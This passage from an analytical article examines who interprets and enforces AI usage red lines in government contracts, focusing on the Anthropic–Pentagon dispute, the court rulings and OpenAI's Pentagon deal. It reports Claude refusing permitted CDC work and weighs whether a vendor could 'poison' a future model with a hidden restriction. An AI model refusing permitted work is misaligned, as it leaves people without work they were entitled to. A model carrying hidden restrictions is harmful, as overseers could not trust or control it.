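# Who decides whether an AI usage red line has been violated

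## What a red line is and how a violation is found

An AI usage red line is a use of an AI system that a contract or policy forbids outright. The best-known red lines bar governments from using AI for mass surveillance of their own citizens or for weapons that kill without human control. AI companies (the vendors) sell systems to government bodies (the customers) under contracts that may contain such limits, and the two sides can disagree about whether a particular use crossed one. Who settles that disagreement became a public question in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, since September 2025 also the Department of War) broke with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over these two red lines. *Aligning Anthropic*, a post about the break on the blog Strange Loop Canon, argues that the quarrel was less about the lines than about who decides what they are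 and when they have been crossed.

Technology contracts commonly limit how a product may be used. A vendor may bar its product from certain countries or industries, or from use by children (*Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance*, Chatham House expert comment, 2026). The contract matters more for AI because, unlike nuclear technology and aviation, AI has no binding treaties. The people negotiating a purchase therefore end up deciding whether a model may help to select targets or watch a population.

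### From usage policy to contract

Red lines usually start in a usage policy, the vendor's written list of permitted and forbidden uses. In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget director told federal agencies to request this policy whenever they invite bids for a large language model (Vought, 2025). He noted that the original developer typically writes it. The memo does not bind national security systems.

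Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a typical example, covers everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or a reseller. Its prohibitions include weapons development, battlefield management and tracking a person's location without consent. An army or a police force could do little of its ordinary work under those terms, so Anthropic may tailor the restrictions for certain government customers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. It has done so for some time. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use the model for foreign intelligence analysis. The public policy therefore doesn't reliably show what a given agency has promised. That depends on the agency's contract, which can adopt, change or override the policy.

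How the policy gets into the contract depends on how the government buys. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes the main routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. An agency that buys AI as an ordinary commercial product starts from the vendor's standard terms, including the usage policy. An agency that adds an AI feature to an existing software licence mostly takes the terms of that licence. If it orders from the catalogue of the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, it gets the terms GSA agreed to. The two sides write the limits together only in slower, fully negotiated purchases or in flexible agreements called "other transactions". The Pentagon used "other transactions" in 2025 for deals worth up to $200 million each with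 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

All of these can be direct dealings between vendor and government. A current example is GSA's agreement with Anthropic, which GSA expanded in October 2026, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Often, though, a third company acts as an intermediary. The court noted in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude through the software firm Palantir since November 2024. Palantir built the model into its own platform and Amazon's cloud division hosted it, according to McKay in *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models*.

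In such a chain, the limits have to reach the end user. Anthropic's terms for customers on Google's Vertex cloud platform did this by incorporating the usage policy by reference and requiring the customer to make reasonable efforts to see that its own users complied (Anthropic, 2024). For Claude at the Pentagon, it was the platform partners who agreed to the usage policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer that suspects a violation at the end of the chain would presumably have to start with the company in the middle.

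Under the Pentagon's codified rules for buying cloud services (*239.7602-1 General*), contracting officers incorporate the provider's terms of service into the contract after checking them against federal law and the agency's needs. That wording may no longer be in force, since the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* put revised text into use in February 2026.

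A contract can also override the vendor's policy. GSA issued an AI clause in autumn 2026 as a policy that contracting officers can use before formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause, where it applies, takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. Whether a vendor's ban survives in such a contract then depends on whether it conflicts with the clause, and the parties can dispute that.

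### What a red line adds

Much of a usage policy repeats the law. The first heading in Anthropic's policy, for example, is a ban on illegal activity. Repeating the law in a contract still has some effect. Tillipman distinguishes how far a restriction reaches from who can enforce it. If a contract restates a constitutional limit on searches, the contract forbids no additional searches, but the vendor, which previously had no standing to complain, can now complain of a breach of its own agreement.

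A red line of the kind Anthropic wanted prohibits some uses even if they are legal, so it conflicts with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use the system for anything the law allows. It is also the part of the usage policy that the vendor will not give up in negotiations. The policy for the Pentagon's work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but it kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

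None of this physically stops anyone from crossing a red line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Such a limit has an effect only if people can find out that someone broke it and then respond.

### Five steps and a waiting period

Finding and acting on a violation takes five steps. Someone has to notice a use, establish the facts, interpret the red line's wording, decide whether the use violated it, and apply a consequence. One body can do all of this, or several can divide the steps among them.

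Whether a violation is noticed depends on who can see how the model is used. Anthropic has a team that monitors use of its commercial products. In the models it built for national security customers, a monitoring program records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. Under the 2024 terms for Vertex, Anthropic received figures on the volume of a customer's use but not its content. When the vendor can't see how its model is used, the first sign of a violation has to come from the customer's own staff, a contractor or a journalist.

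A classifier, a program that scores prompts or outputs for signs of a forbidden use, can flag permitted work, and Anthropic warns users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had some of its prompts refused because it was using the general commercial version of Claude. Nobody had broken a rule, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. To establish what happened after a flag, somebody needs the logs, the input data, and some account of what the customer did with the answer, and the customer usually holds all three.

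To find a violation, someone must establish what happened and then interpret the rule to decide whether it was broken. Anthropic's policy forbids tracking a person's movements, including by analysing data that someone else collected earlier, but permits "aggregated or anonymized analysis". Counting the visitors to a railway station is clearly permitted. Counting the visitors to a small office on a day when only three people came is a harder case, and two careful readers with identical logs could disagree about it. Interpretive authority is the power to decide, in a way that binds the other side, what the limit means and whether a given use breaks it. A company that publishes its reading of its own policy has this authority only if the customer must act on that reading.

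The party that decides a violation has occurred may not be able to impose a consequence. Anthropic can warn a commercial user, or slow, suspend or end the service. But it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is in place on the Pentagon's systems. Even if a vendor in that position were right about a violation, it would have to ask the customer to stop, refuse to supply the next model, or go to court. By contrast, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA's new clause allows the government, as the customer, to suspend its use of a model "at any time".

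The default outcome is what happens while a dispute is unresolved: the use continues, it stops, or a penalty takes effect. This can matter more than the eventual ruling, because the side that the default favours has little reason to hurry. The US government and the builders of the A-12, a cancelled Navy aircraft, litigated for more than twenty years, and an AI model would be obsolete long before a dispute like that ended. But if a vendor can halt a use on suspicion, it might do so in the middle of a military operation, which Strange Loop Canon lists among the Pentagon's reported objections.

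Different parties can carry out these steps. For commercial users of Claude, Anthropic alone monitors use, interprets the rules, decides whether they were broken and cuts off access. On the Pentagon's networks, Anthropic wrote the red lines, but the customer held the evidence and had the ability to shut the system off.

### The same evidence, opposite rulings

The choice of decider matters even when everyone is honest and agrees on the evidence. A decider can find a violation that didn't happen or miss one that did, and these two mistakes do not harm the decider equally.

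Let p be the probability that the use crossed the line. Let H be the harm of missing a violation, and C the cost of stopping a lawful use (lawful here in the sense that it broke neither the law nor the contract). A party that lets the use continue faces an expected harm of pH. If it stops the use, it faces an expected cost of (1 − p)C. It should act when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, and rearranging that gives a threshold:

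t = C/(C + H)

The party acts when p is above t. Only the ratio of H to C matters, so the units can be anything. As an illustration, a vendor that fears a surveillance scandal and loses little by pausing one customer's project might have H = 9 and C = 1. A customer for whom an interrupted mission would be a disaster and a missed violation a minor embarrassment might have H = 1 and C = 9. A third party weighs the two mistakes equally. All three look at the same file and agree that there is a 30% chance of a violation.

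| Decider | H | C | Threshold | Expected harm if the use continues | Expected cost if it stops | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 9 | 1 | 10% | 2.7 | 0.7 | Stop |
| Customer | 1 | 9 | 90% | 0.3 | 6.3 | Continue |
| Third party | 5 | 5 | 50% | 1.5 | 3.5 | Continue |

The vendor and customer will disagree about every case where the probability of a violation is between 10% and 90%, which probably covers most of the cases worth arguing about. Only strong new evidence would settle such a case. Raising the customer's estimate from 30% to 90% would take evidence 21 times as likely to turn up if there was a violation as if there was none. A neutral arbiter won't necessarily side with the vendor, and the one in this case rules for the customer.

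The costs can also change. Anthropic's commercial policy lets it act when it merely suspects that a user may have broken the rules. That looks like a low threshold, which makes sense when losing one user costs little. But if a government can answer a suspension by cutting the vendor off from all federal business, the vendor's C might rise from 1 to 9. Its threshold would then rise from 10% to 50%, and it would let the 30% case pass even though its view of surveillance hadn't changed. Tillipman raises a similar concern when she argues that companies afraid to negotiate will not push back.

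The formula optimistically treats p as a single number that everyone agrees on. The 30% might combine a 60% chance that the facts are as alleged with a 50% chance that the contract's wording covers them. Whoever has the authority to interpret the contract controls the second figure. If the customer has that authority and reads the wording narrowly, the second figure drops to zero and so does p, and no amount of log evidence can raise it to anyone's threshold.

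In a hypothetical case, an agency buys commercial location data, the records of people's movements that data brokers sell, and asks an AI model which residents of a city visited certain places. Its contract for the model forbids mass surveillance of the country's citizens. In the United States the purchase itself would be legal, as Axios notes in *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, as Anthropic's chief executive notes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

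## Anthropic and the Pentagon: limits written by the vendor

Anthropic wanted its contracts to prohibit using Claude for that kind of surveillance even where the law allows it, and the Pentagon accepted this for about two years. The dispute that ended the arrangement is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued in two courts and the government filed its internal papers on the public docket. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed those papers and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. A month later, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon in the companion case.

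### Two years under Anthropic's terms

In March 2025, when the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, the models Anthropic built for national security customers, the terms already banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials don't seem to have minded. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support classified projects at the Top Secret level. In June 2025 Claude won approval for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work, and the $200 million agreement followed in July. According to Lin, the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

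### What Anthropic could see and do

The evidence before Lin showed that Anthropic had no access to the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores. This ruled out the claim in some early commentary that the company's engineers were monitoring the Pentagon's queries. The monitoring program in Claude Gov also couldn't block a prompt or change the model's behaviour.

Anthropic also couldn't modify the model once the Pentagon had it. It could only train a new model and offer it as a replacement, and the Pentagon controlled when to install it. Before installation, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested the new model with prompts that imitated real tasks. Anthropic answered questions and responded to feedback, but it didn't run or supervise the tests.

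Suppose that in 2025 an analyst had given Claude Gov a year of purchased location data and asked it to trace the movements of thousands of Americans. The model might have refused. If it had complied, the monitoring program might have given the prompts high scores, but Anthropic would have learned of it only if somebody in the government or at a contractor disclosed it.

### The negotiations

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. From December 4 to March 4 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research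 and engineering. Michael presumably could make few concessions after January 9, when Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts.

Amodei gave Michael mostly practical reasons for the limits. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, given how serious a mistake could be, and in surveillance it might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". On January 15 he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations. But in court, Anthropic said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

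It matters which of these reasons a red line is based on. If the line exists because the model makes too many errors, test results are relevant, the vendor knows a lot about them, and the line can change as models improve. But test results can't settle whether a democracy should use AI to watch its own citizens. Anthropic has no special expertise on that question, and Hegseth's later complaint about "unelected tech executives" is strongest there.

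### Who would say what the limits meant

Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at the December 4 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. In the memorandum he wrote in March to justify action against Anthropic, he accused the company of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain" but gave no basis for the charge. He supplied his account of the December remark three weeks later, in a declaration to the court. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy, and she treated the remark as an offer to permit exceptions.

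Both descriptions fit the remark. Under a ban without exceptions, the customer can't ask for one, so an exception procedure loosens the limit. But a commander who intends to honour the contract, and finds during an operation that he has crossed a red line, would have to wait for a company to answer his call. The Pentagon had good reason to dislike that procedure. It still gave the company much less power than a role in approving operations would, since the great majority of operations would never come near either line.

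Only one actual military use came up. An Anthropic executive, whom Michael did not name, commented on Claude's part in an operation in an exchange with a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. Lin's order does not identify the operation, but press reports pointed to the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the comment to mean that Anthropic's leadership was questioning the use, and his memorandum lists the comment as the last thing that made the company a threat.

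Anthropic said it had no objection. Amodei told the Pentagon this before Hegseth took any action, and the government did not dispute it. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive had asked if Claude could do the task, if the operation was legal or moral, or something else. Michael pointed to no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and he wrote that the terms "clearly permitted" it.

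The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave the episode more weight. They described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, which left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". But if Michael thought the terms were clear and Amodei agreed with him about the result, it's hard to see where the uncertainty about the contract came from. The majority's account makes more sense if the question itself unsettled the Pentagon, as a supplier's question during an operation can do even when the eventual answer is reassuring.

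A vendor that cannot see how its model is used has few ways to find out other than asking. Anthropic asked a contractor, and the Pentagon held that against the company. If other vendors conclude that asking is dangerous, violations of their red lines will go unnoticed unless someone leaks them.

Drafts on human oversight included the words "as appropriate", which raised a smaller version of the interpretation problem. A clause that requires human oversight of a weapon obliges the Pentagon to keep a person in control. With "as appropriate" added, the Pentagon must do so only when someone judges it appropriate, and unless the contract names another judge, that will be a commander or a Pentagon lawyer. The clause is then self-judging, meaning that the party it binds also decides when it applies.

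Military planners could defend the phrase, since the oversight that suits a planned strike may be too slow against incoming missiles. But it fits poorly with Anthropic's reasons. In his public refusal on February 26, Amodei wrote that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". What a commander considers appropriate does not change how often the model makes mistakes. Lin made no finding about the phrase, so her order does not settle who would have made the final decision under the drafts.

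Hegseth made the broadest charge, writing on February 27 that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei had written the day before that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In his memorandum, Michael used "veto" in two senses. He called terms stricter than the law "an operational veto", and he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle if the company felt someone had crossed a red line.

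In the lawsuit, Michael swore on March 17 that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but he dropped the claim from his next declaration a week later. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern" and that they worried about what Anthropic might put into a future model.

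### From refusal to designation

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential.

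Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. A little over an hour later Hegseth directed the Pentagon to make the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

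Michael finished his four-page memorandum on Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. In the memorandum, Michael described a risk that rose in stages, first with Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law, then with the alleged approval role and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and finally with the question about the operation. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

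Michael had negotiated for the Pentagon and then assessed the risk that the other side posed. The department's regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over the job for AI in a reorganisation, but nobody had amended the regulations. So far as the record shows, no one outside the negotiation checked his account of it before Hegseth acted.

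Hegseth used two statutes, so there are two rulings. Challenges under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains, go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Challenges under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, an older law for the Pentagon's national security systems, start in a district court. Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9. Lin blocked the measures before her on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the finances of "a single private company" against judicial interference with military AI during an active conflict.

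The definitions of a supply chain risk look alike at first glance, but they differ in places that turned out to matter.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
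| With what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt, or "otherwise degrade" | Surveil, deny, disrupt, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Which systems | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Ruling | Lin, August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026: exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. Congress passed that law to keep hostile suppliers from slipping counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. She read it as covering "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had stated its limits openly and defended them for months in emails that she described as respectful. She found no reasoning that connected this conduct to a fear of secret sabotage. She wrote that the statute would hardly restrict the Secretary if a vendor became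 a potential adversary whenever it asked questions or held out for a contract term.

By the time Lin ruled, the government had dropped its technical argument that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It still argued that the company might "poison" a future model, but it conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. The remaining issue was whether the government could trust Anthropic. Lin saw little sign of distrust in the record until the dispute became public, and she thought the government's later behaviour was hard to reconcile with real alarm. Officials continued to discuss Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company, and according to news reports cited in her order, the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

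She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress required. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the Secretary must tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth's letters to Congress listed none. One obvious measure was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government replied that ending its purchases would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael had not raised that concern in his memorandum.

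On the constitutional claims, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She thought a hearing would have mattered because the memorandum rested on a mistake about how the technology works, which Anthropic could easily have corrected. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on any company dealing with both Anthropic and the military.

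Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, choose another vendor, end its contracts lawfully and insist on "any lawful use" in new ones. She ruled only on the punishment that went beyond those steps.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, considered a more broadly worded statute. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "otherwise manipulate" its function or use. The D.C. Circuit found ample support for applying this language to Claude. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to block tasks it wants to prevent, and Katsas noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped work that government users requested.

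This counts as manipulation only if the word means something like controlling how a product works. That meaning cannot require deceit or ill will, because Anthropic told everyone about its restrictions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's account of the law described different threats. The surrounding words also weaken Katsas's reading. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malicious tampering, and courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it.

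Still, I think Katsas's reading is respectable. The 2018 law has "any person" where the older one has "an adversary", and "manipulate" where the older one has "subvert" and "degrade". Someone who wanted the law to cover more than enemies might well have made those changes.

That reading is too broad. Every AI company, including those the Pentagon still buys from, trains its models to refuse some requests. If trained restrictions count as manipulation, the definition fits all of these companies, and the Secretary's judgment determines which ones are excluded. He must still determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its petition for a rehearing, complains of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility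 or bad motive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide the free speech claim, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). She and Lin both sided against the Pentagon on statutory grounds, though they were interpreting different laws.

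Katsas and Lin disagreed most directly about why Hegseth acted. Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion was a serious harm, but he saw no link between the two. Anthropic had campaigned for AI limits since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it contracts throughout 2024 and 2025. Talks continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and Hegseth acted only when Anthropic turned down the contract term.

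Lin made the same kind of argument in reverse. The usage limits had also been in place for two years without causing alarm, so they alone could not explain the punishment. She thought the difference was that Anthropic was now criticising the Pentagon in public.

The timeline can't show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of the term or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26 contained both. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", which supports Lin's explanation, and demanded access for every lawful purpose, which supports Katsas's. Michael's "very close" email suggests that a signature might have ended the matter, which fits a contract dispute fairly well and a fear of sabotage very badly. But the government also argued before Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If that was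 the real worry, signing would not have resolved it, and Katsas's explanation is much less convincing.

The courts also differed over Anthropic's opportunity to be heard. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and let it contest the exclusion afterwards. Section 4713 lets the Secretary delay notice for urgent national security reasons, while Lin saw no urgency in the case before her.

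### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all the court's active judges. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction is before the Ninth Circuit, which both sides had asked to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

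For now, the panel's ruling leaves Claude excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under § 4713. Lin's ruling removes the § 3252 designation, the wider boycott and the orders that most of the agencies in her case had used to cut off Anthropic.

Both cases were about what the government may do to a vendor that won't change its terms. No one asked either court to decide who interprets a red line in a contract still in force, and neither did. The Pentagon never admitted to crossing a line and Anthropic never accused it of doing so, so the judges had no alleged violation to compare with the contract's wording.

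In a case about what the terms mean, Anthropic would need evidence of a particular use, and it might have to start with a contractor rather than the Pentagon. If Anthropic won, the Pentagon could refuse to buy Claude again.

The two rulings affect whether a vendor would dare to start such a case, because Lin's lowers the risk of heavy losses and the D.C. Circuit's raises it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. That dispute was over future terms, and a vendor that accused the Pentagon of an actual violation could reasonably expect greater losses.

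### Did Anthropic have a veto?

Anthropic had no veto, in the sense of a power to stop a use already under way, and by the summer the government had stopped arguing that it did. In any dispute, the use continued by default.

A contract can still restrain a customer that intends to keep its word. An officer who reads the terms, decides that a mission crosses a red line and calls it off has obeyed a company's rule, even though the company will never know. Supporters of the Pentagon object to this kind of control. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The objection is fair where the wording is vague. But the Pentagon had worked under these two limits for two years, and the record contains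 only one question about one operation, which Amodei answered in the Pentagon's favour.

The stronger reply to Anthropic is that it shapes every new model. Unlike a usage policy, a refusal trained into Claude works wherever Claude is used, without anyone at Anthropic watching. The D.C. Circuit described how the company trains Claude on broad principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom, as well as blocking specific tasks such as making biological weapons. A model with such principles might refuse a surveillance task that no one at Anthropic had anticipated. In that sense, the vendor can interpret a red line in advance for thousands of cases, and the customer learns of that interpretation when the model refuses.

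How much power this gives the vendor depends on what the customer can find out before it installs the model. The Pentagon tests each version on the kind of work it plans to use it for, so a model that openly refuses that work should fail the test, and the Pentagon can keep the old one. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial version. A hidden restriction that appears only in rare circumstances might pass. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic had built one. Any AI vendor could build one, even after signing an "any lawful use" clause, because the clause covers what the customer may do with the model and not how the vendor trained it.

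Anthropic could also refuse to supply the next model. This gives it real bargaining power, but the effect is slow. A refusal hurts the Pentagon only if the installed model stops being good enough before the Pentagon can bring in a replacement from another vendor. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that a replacement takes around six months, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. If the installed Claude would have stayed useful for a year, a refusal would have left no gap. If a rival had already made it obsolete, the Pentagon could buy from the rival.

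A vendor has more power when nobody else offers anything comparable. The government showed interest in Mythos only weeks after calling Anthropic a threat, which suggests that it sometimes saw no good substitute. Even then, officials might be able to use the Defense Production Act to compel the vendor to comply, and Hegseth had already mentioned it.

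## OpenAI and the Pentagon: legal limits and vendor-run safeguards

OpenAI's agreement of February 27, 2026 lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", the term that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says the deal still protects Anthropic's two red lines, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28 and extended on March 2, bases that claim partly on clauses in the contract and partly on OpenAI's control over the software that determines which requests the model will answer. The post quotes a few paragraphs of the contract, and OpenAI has not published the rest.

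### The published terms

The opening clause makes the Pentagon's permission subject to "applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, find little in that list that would constrain the Pentagon. The Pentagon decides what its operations require, and it could probably write the protocols too.

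Lawfulness is a loose standard here because courts rarely rule on national security questions. A former CIA lawyer argues in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* that a use which is only arguably illegal does not breach a "lawful purposes" clause. A judge might well disagree, but few cases get that far, and until one does, the Pentagon acts on its own lawyers' opinion. For example, no independent court has reviewed the government's purchases of personal data (Laperruque 2026, *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*), even though the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking requires a warrant.

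The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Congress doesn't seem to have regulated autonomous weapons specifically, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, so the main rule is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define "appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers had objected to "as appropriate" in their draft. OpenAI's contract relies on much the same word, in a policy that the Pentagon writes, applies and can change. The limit on high-stakes automated decisions similarly covers only decisions that already need a person's approval.

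The February clause on surveillance listed laws that the Pentagon must obey anyway, among them the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It then forbade "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", which arguably didn't cover a programme with any rules at all. The clause also named only private information. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), this left the Pentagon free to use location, browsing and financial data from brokers.

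Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said at the time that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse such data at scale. That was wrong, at least under the Pentagon's interpretation of the law. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes these purchases, and notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers had approved buying Americans' location data without a warrant.

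After a weekend of criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael to rework the deal. The two paragraphs they added come much closer to a red line. One bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the other, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, and the ban covers "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

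The parties had not yet signed this wording when Axios reported it. In September an OpenAI spokesman said the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). He described an unconditional ban on directing autonomous weapons, but the published clause applies only where a rule already requires human control.

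OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the services. The quoted clauses don't contain this exclusion. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, told The Intercept that he didn't believe it was in the contract. OpenAI wrote in its post that it would need "a new agreement" to serve those agencies, but Altman spoke of "a follow-on modification", which sounds easier to get.

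If the exclusion is binding, it would prevent the Defense Intelligence Agency, a known buyer of location data, from using the model. It might not cover other buyers, such as U.S. Special Operations Command, a military command that bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque also asks whether an excluded agency could work through a joint task force or have another part of the Pentagon run its queries.

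OpenAI was already supplying U.S. Cyber Command under a separate $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training", according to Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. The contract doesn't contradict the exclusion of intelligence agencies, because Cyber Command isn't one. But one general has led both Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time, and organisations that close may be hard to keep apart in practice. The NSA is also interested in frontier models, according to the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

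### One query, two readings

The February text probably allowed the agency in the earlier example to buy location data and ask which residents of a city visited certain places. Most people would read the March text as forbidding this, because the agency is using commercial data to find out where Americans went. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi reprinted an exercise in which Carson set out how a hostile government lawyer could conclude that the March text allows it.

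| Words in the March text | The hostile lawyer's argument |
|---|---|
| "surveillance" | The clause cites FISA, where the term means intercepting communications with a device. Studying purchased records is only data analysis. |
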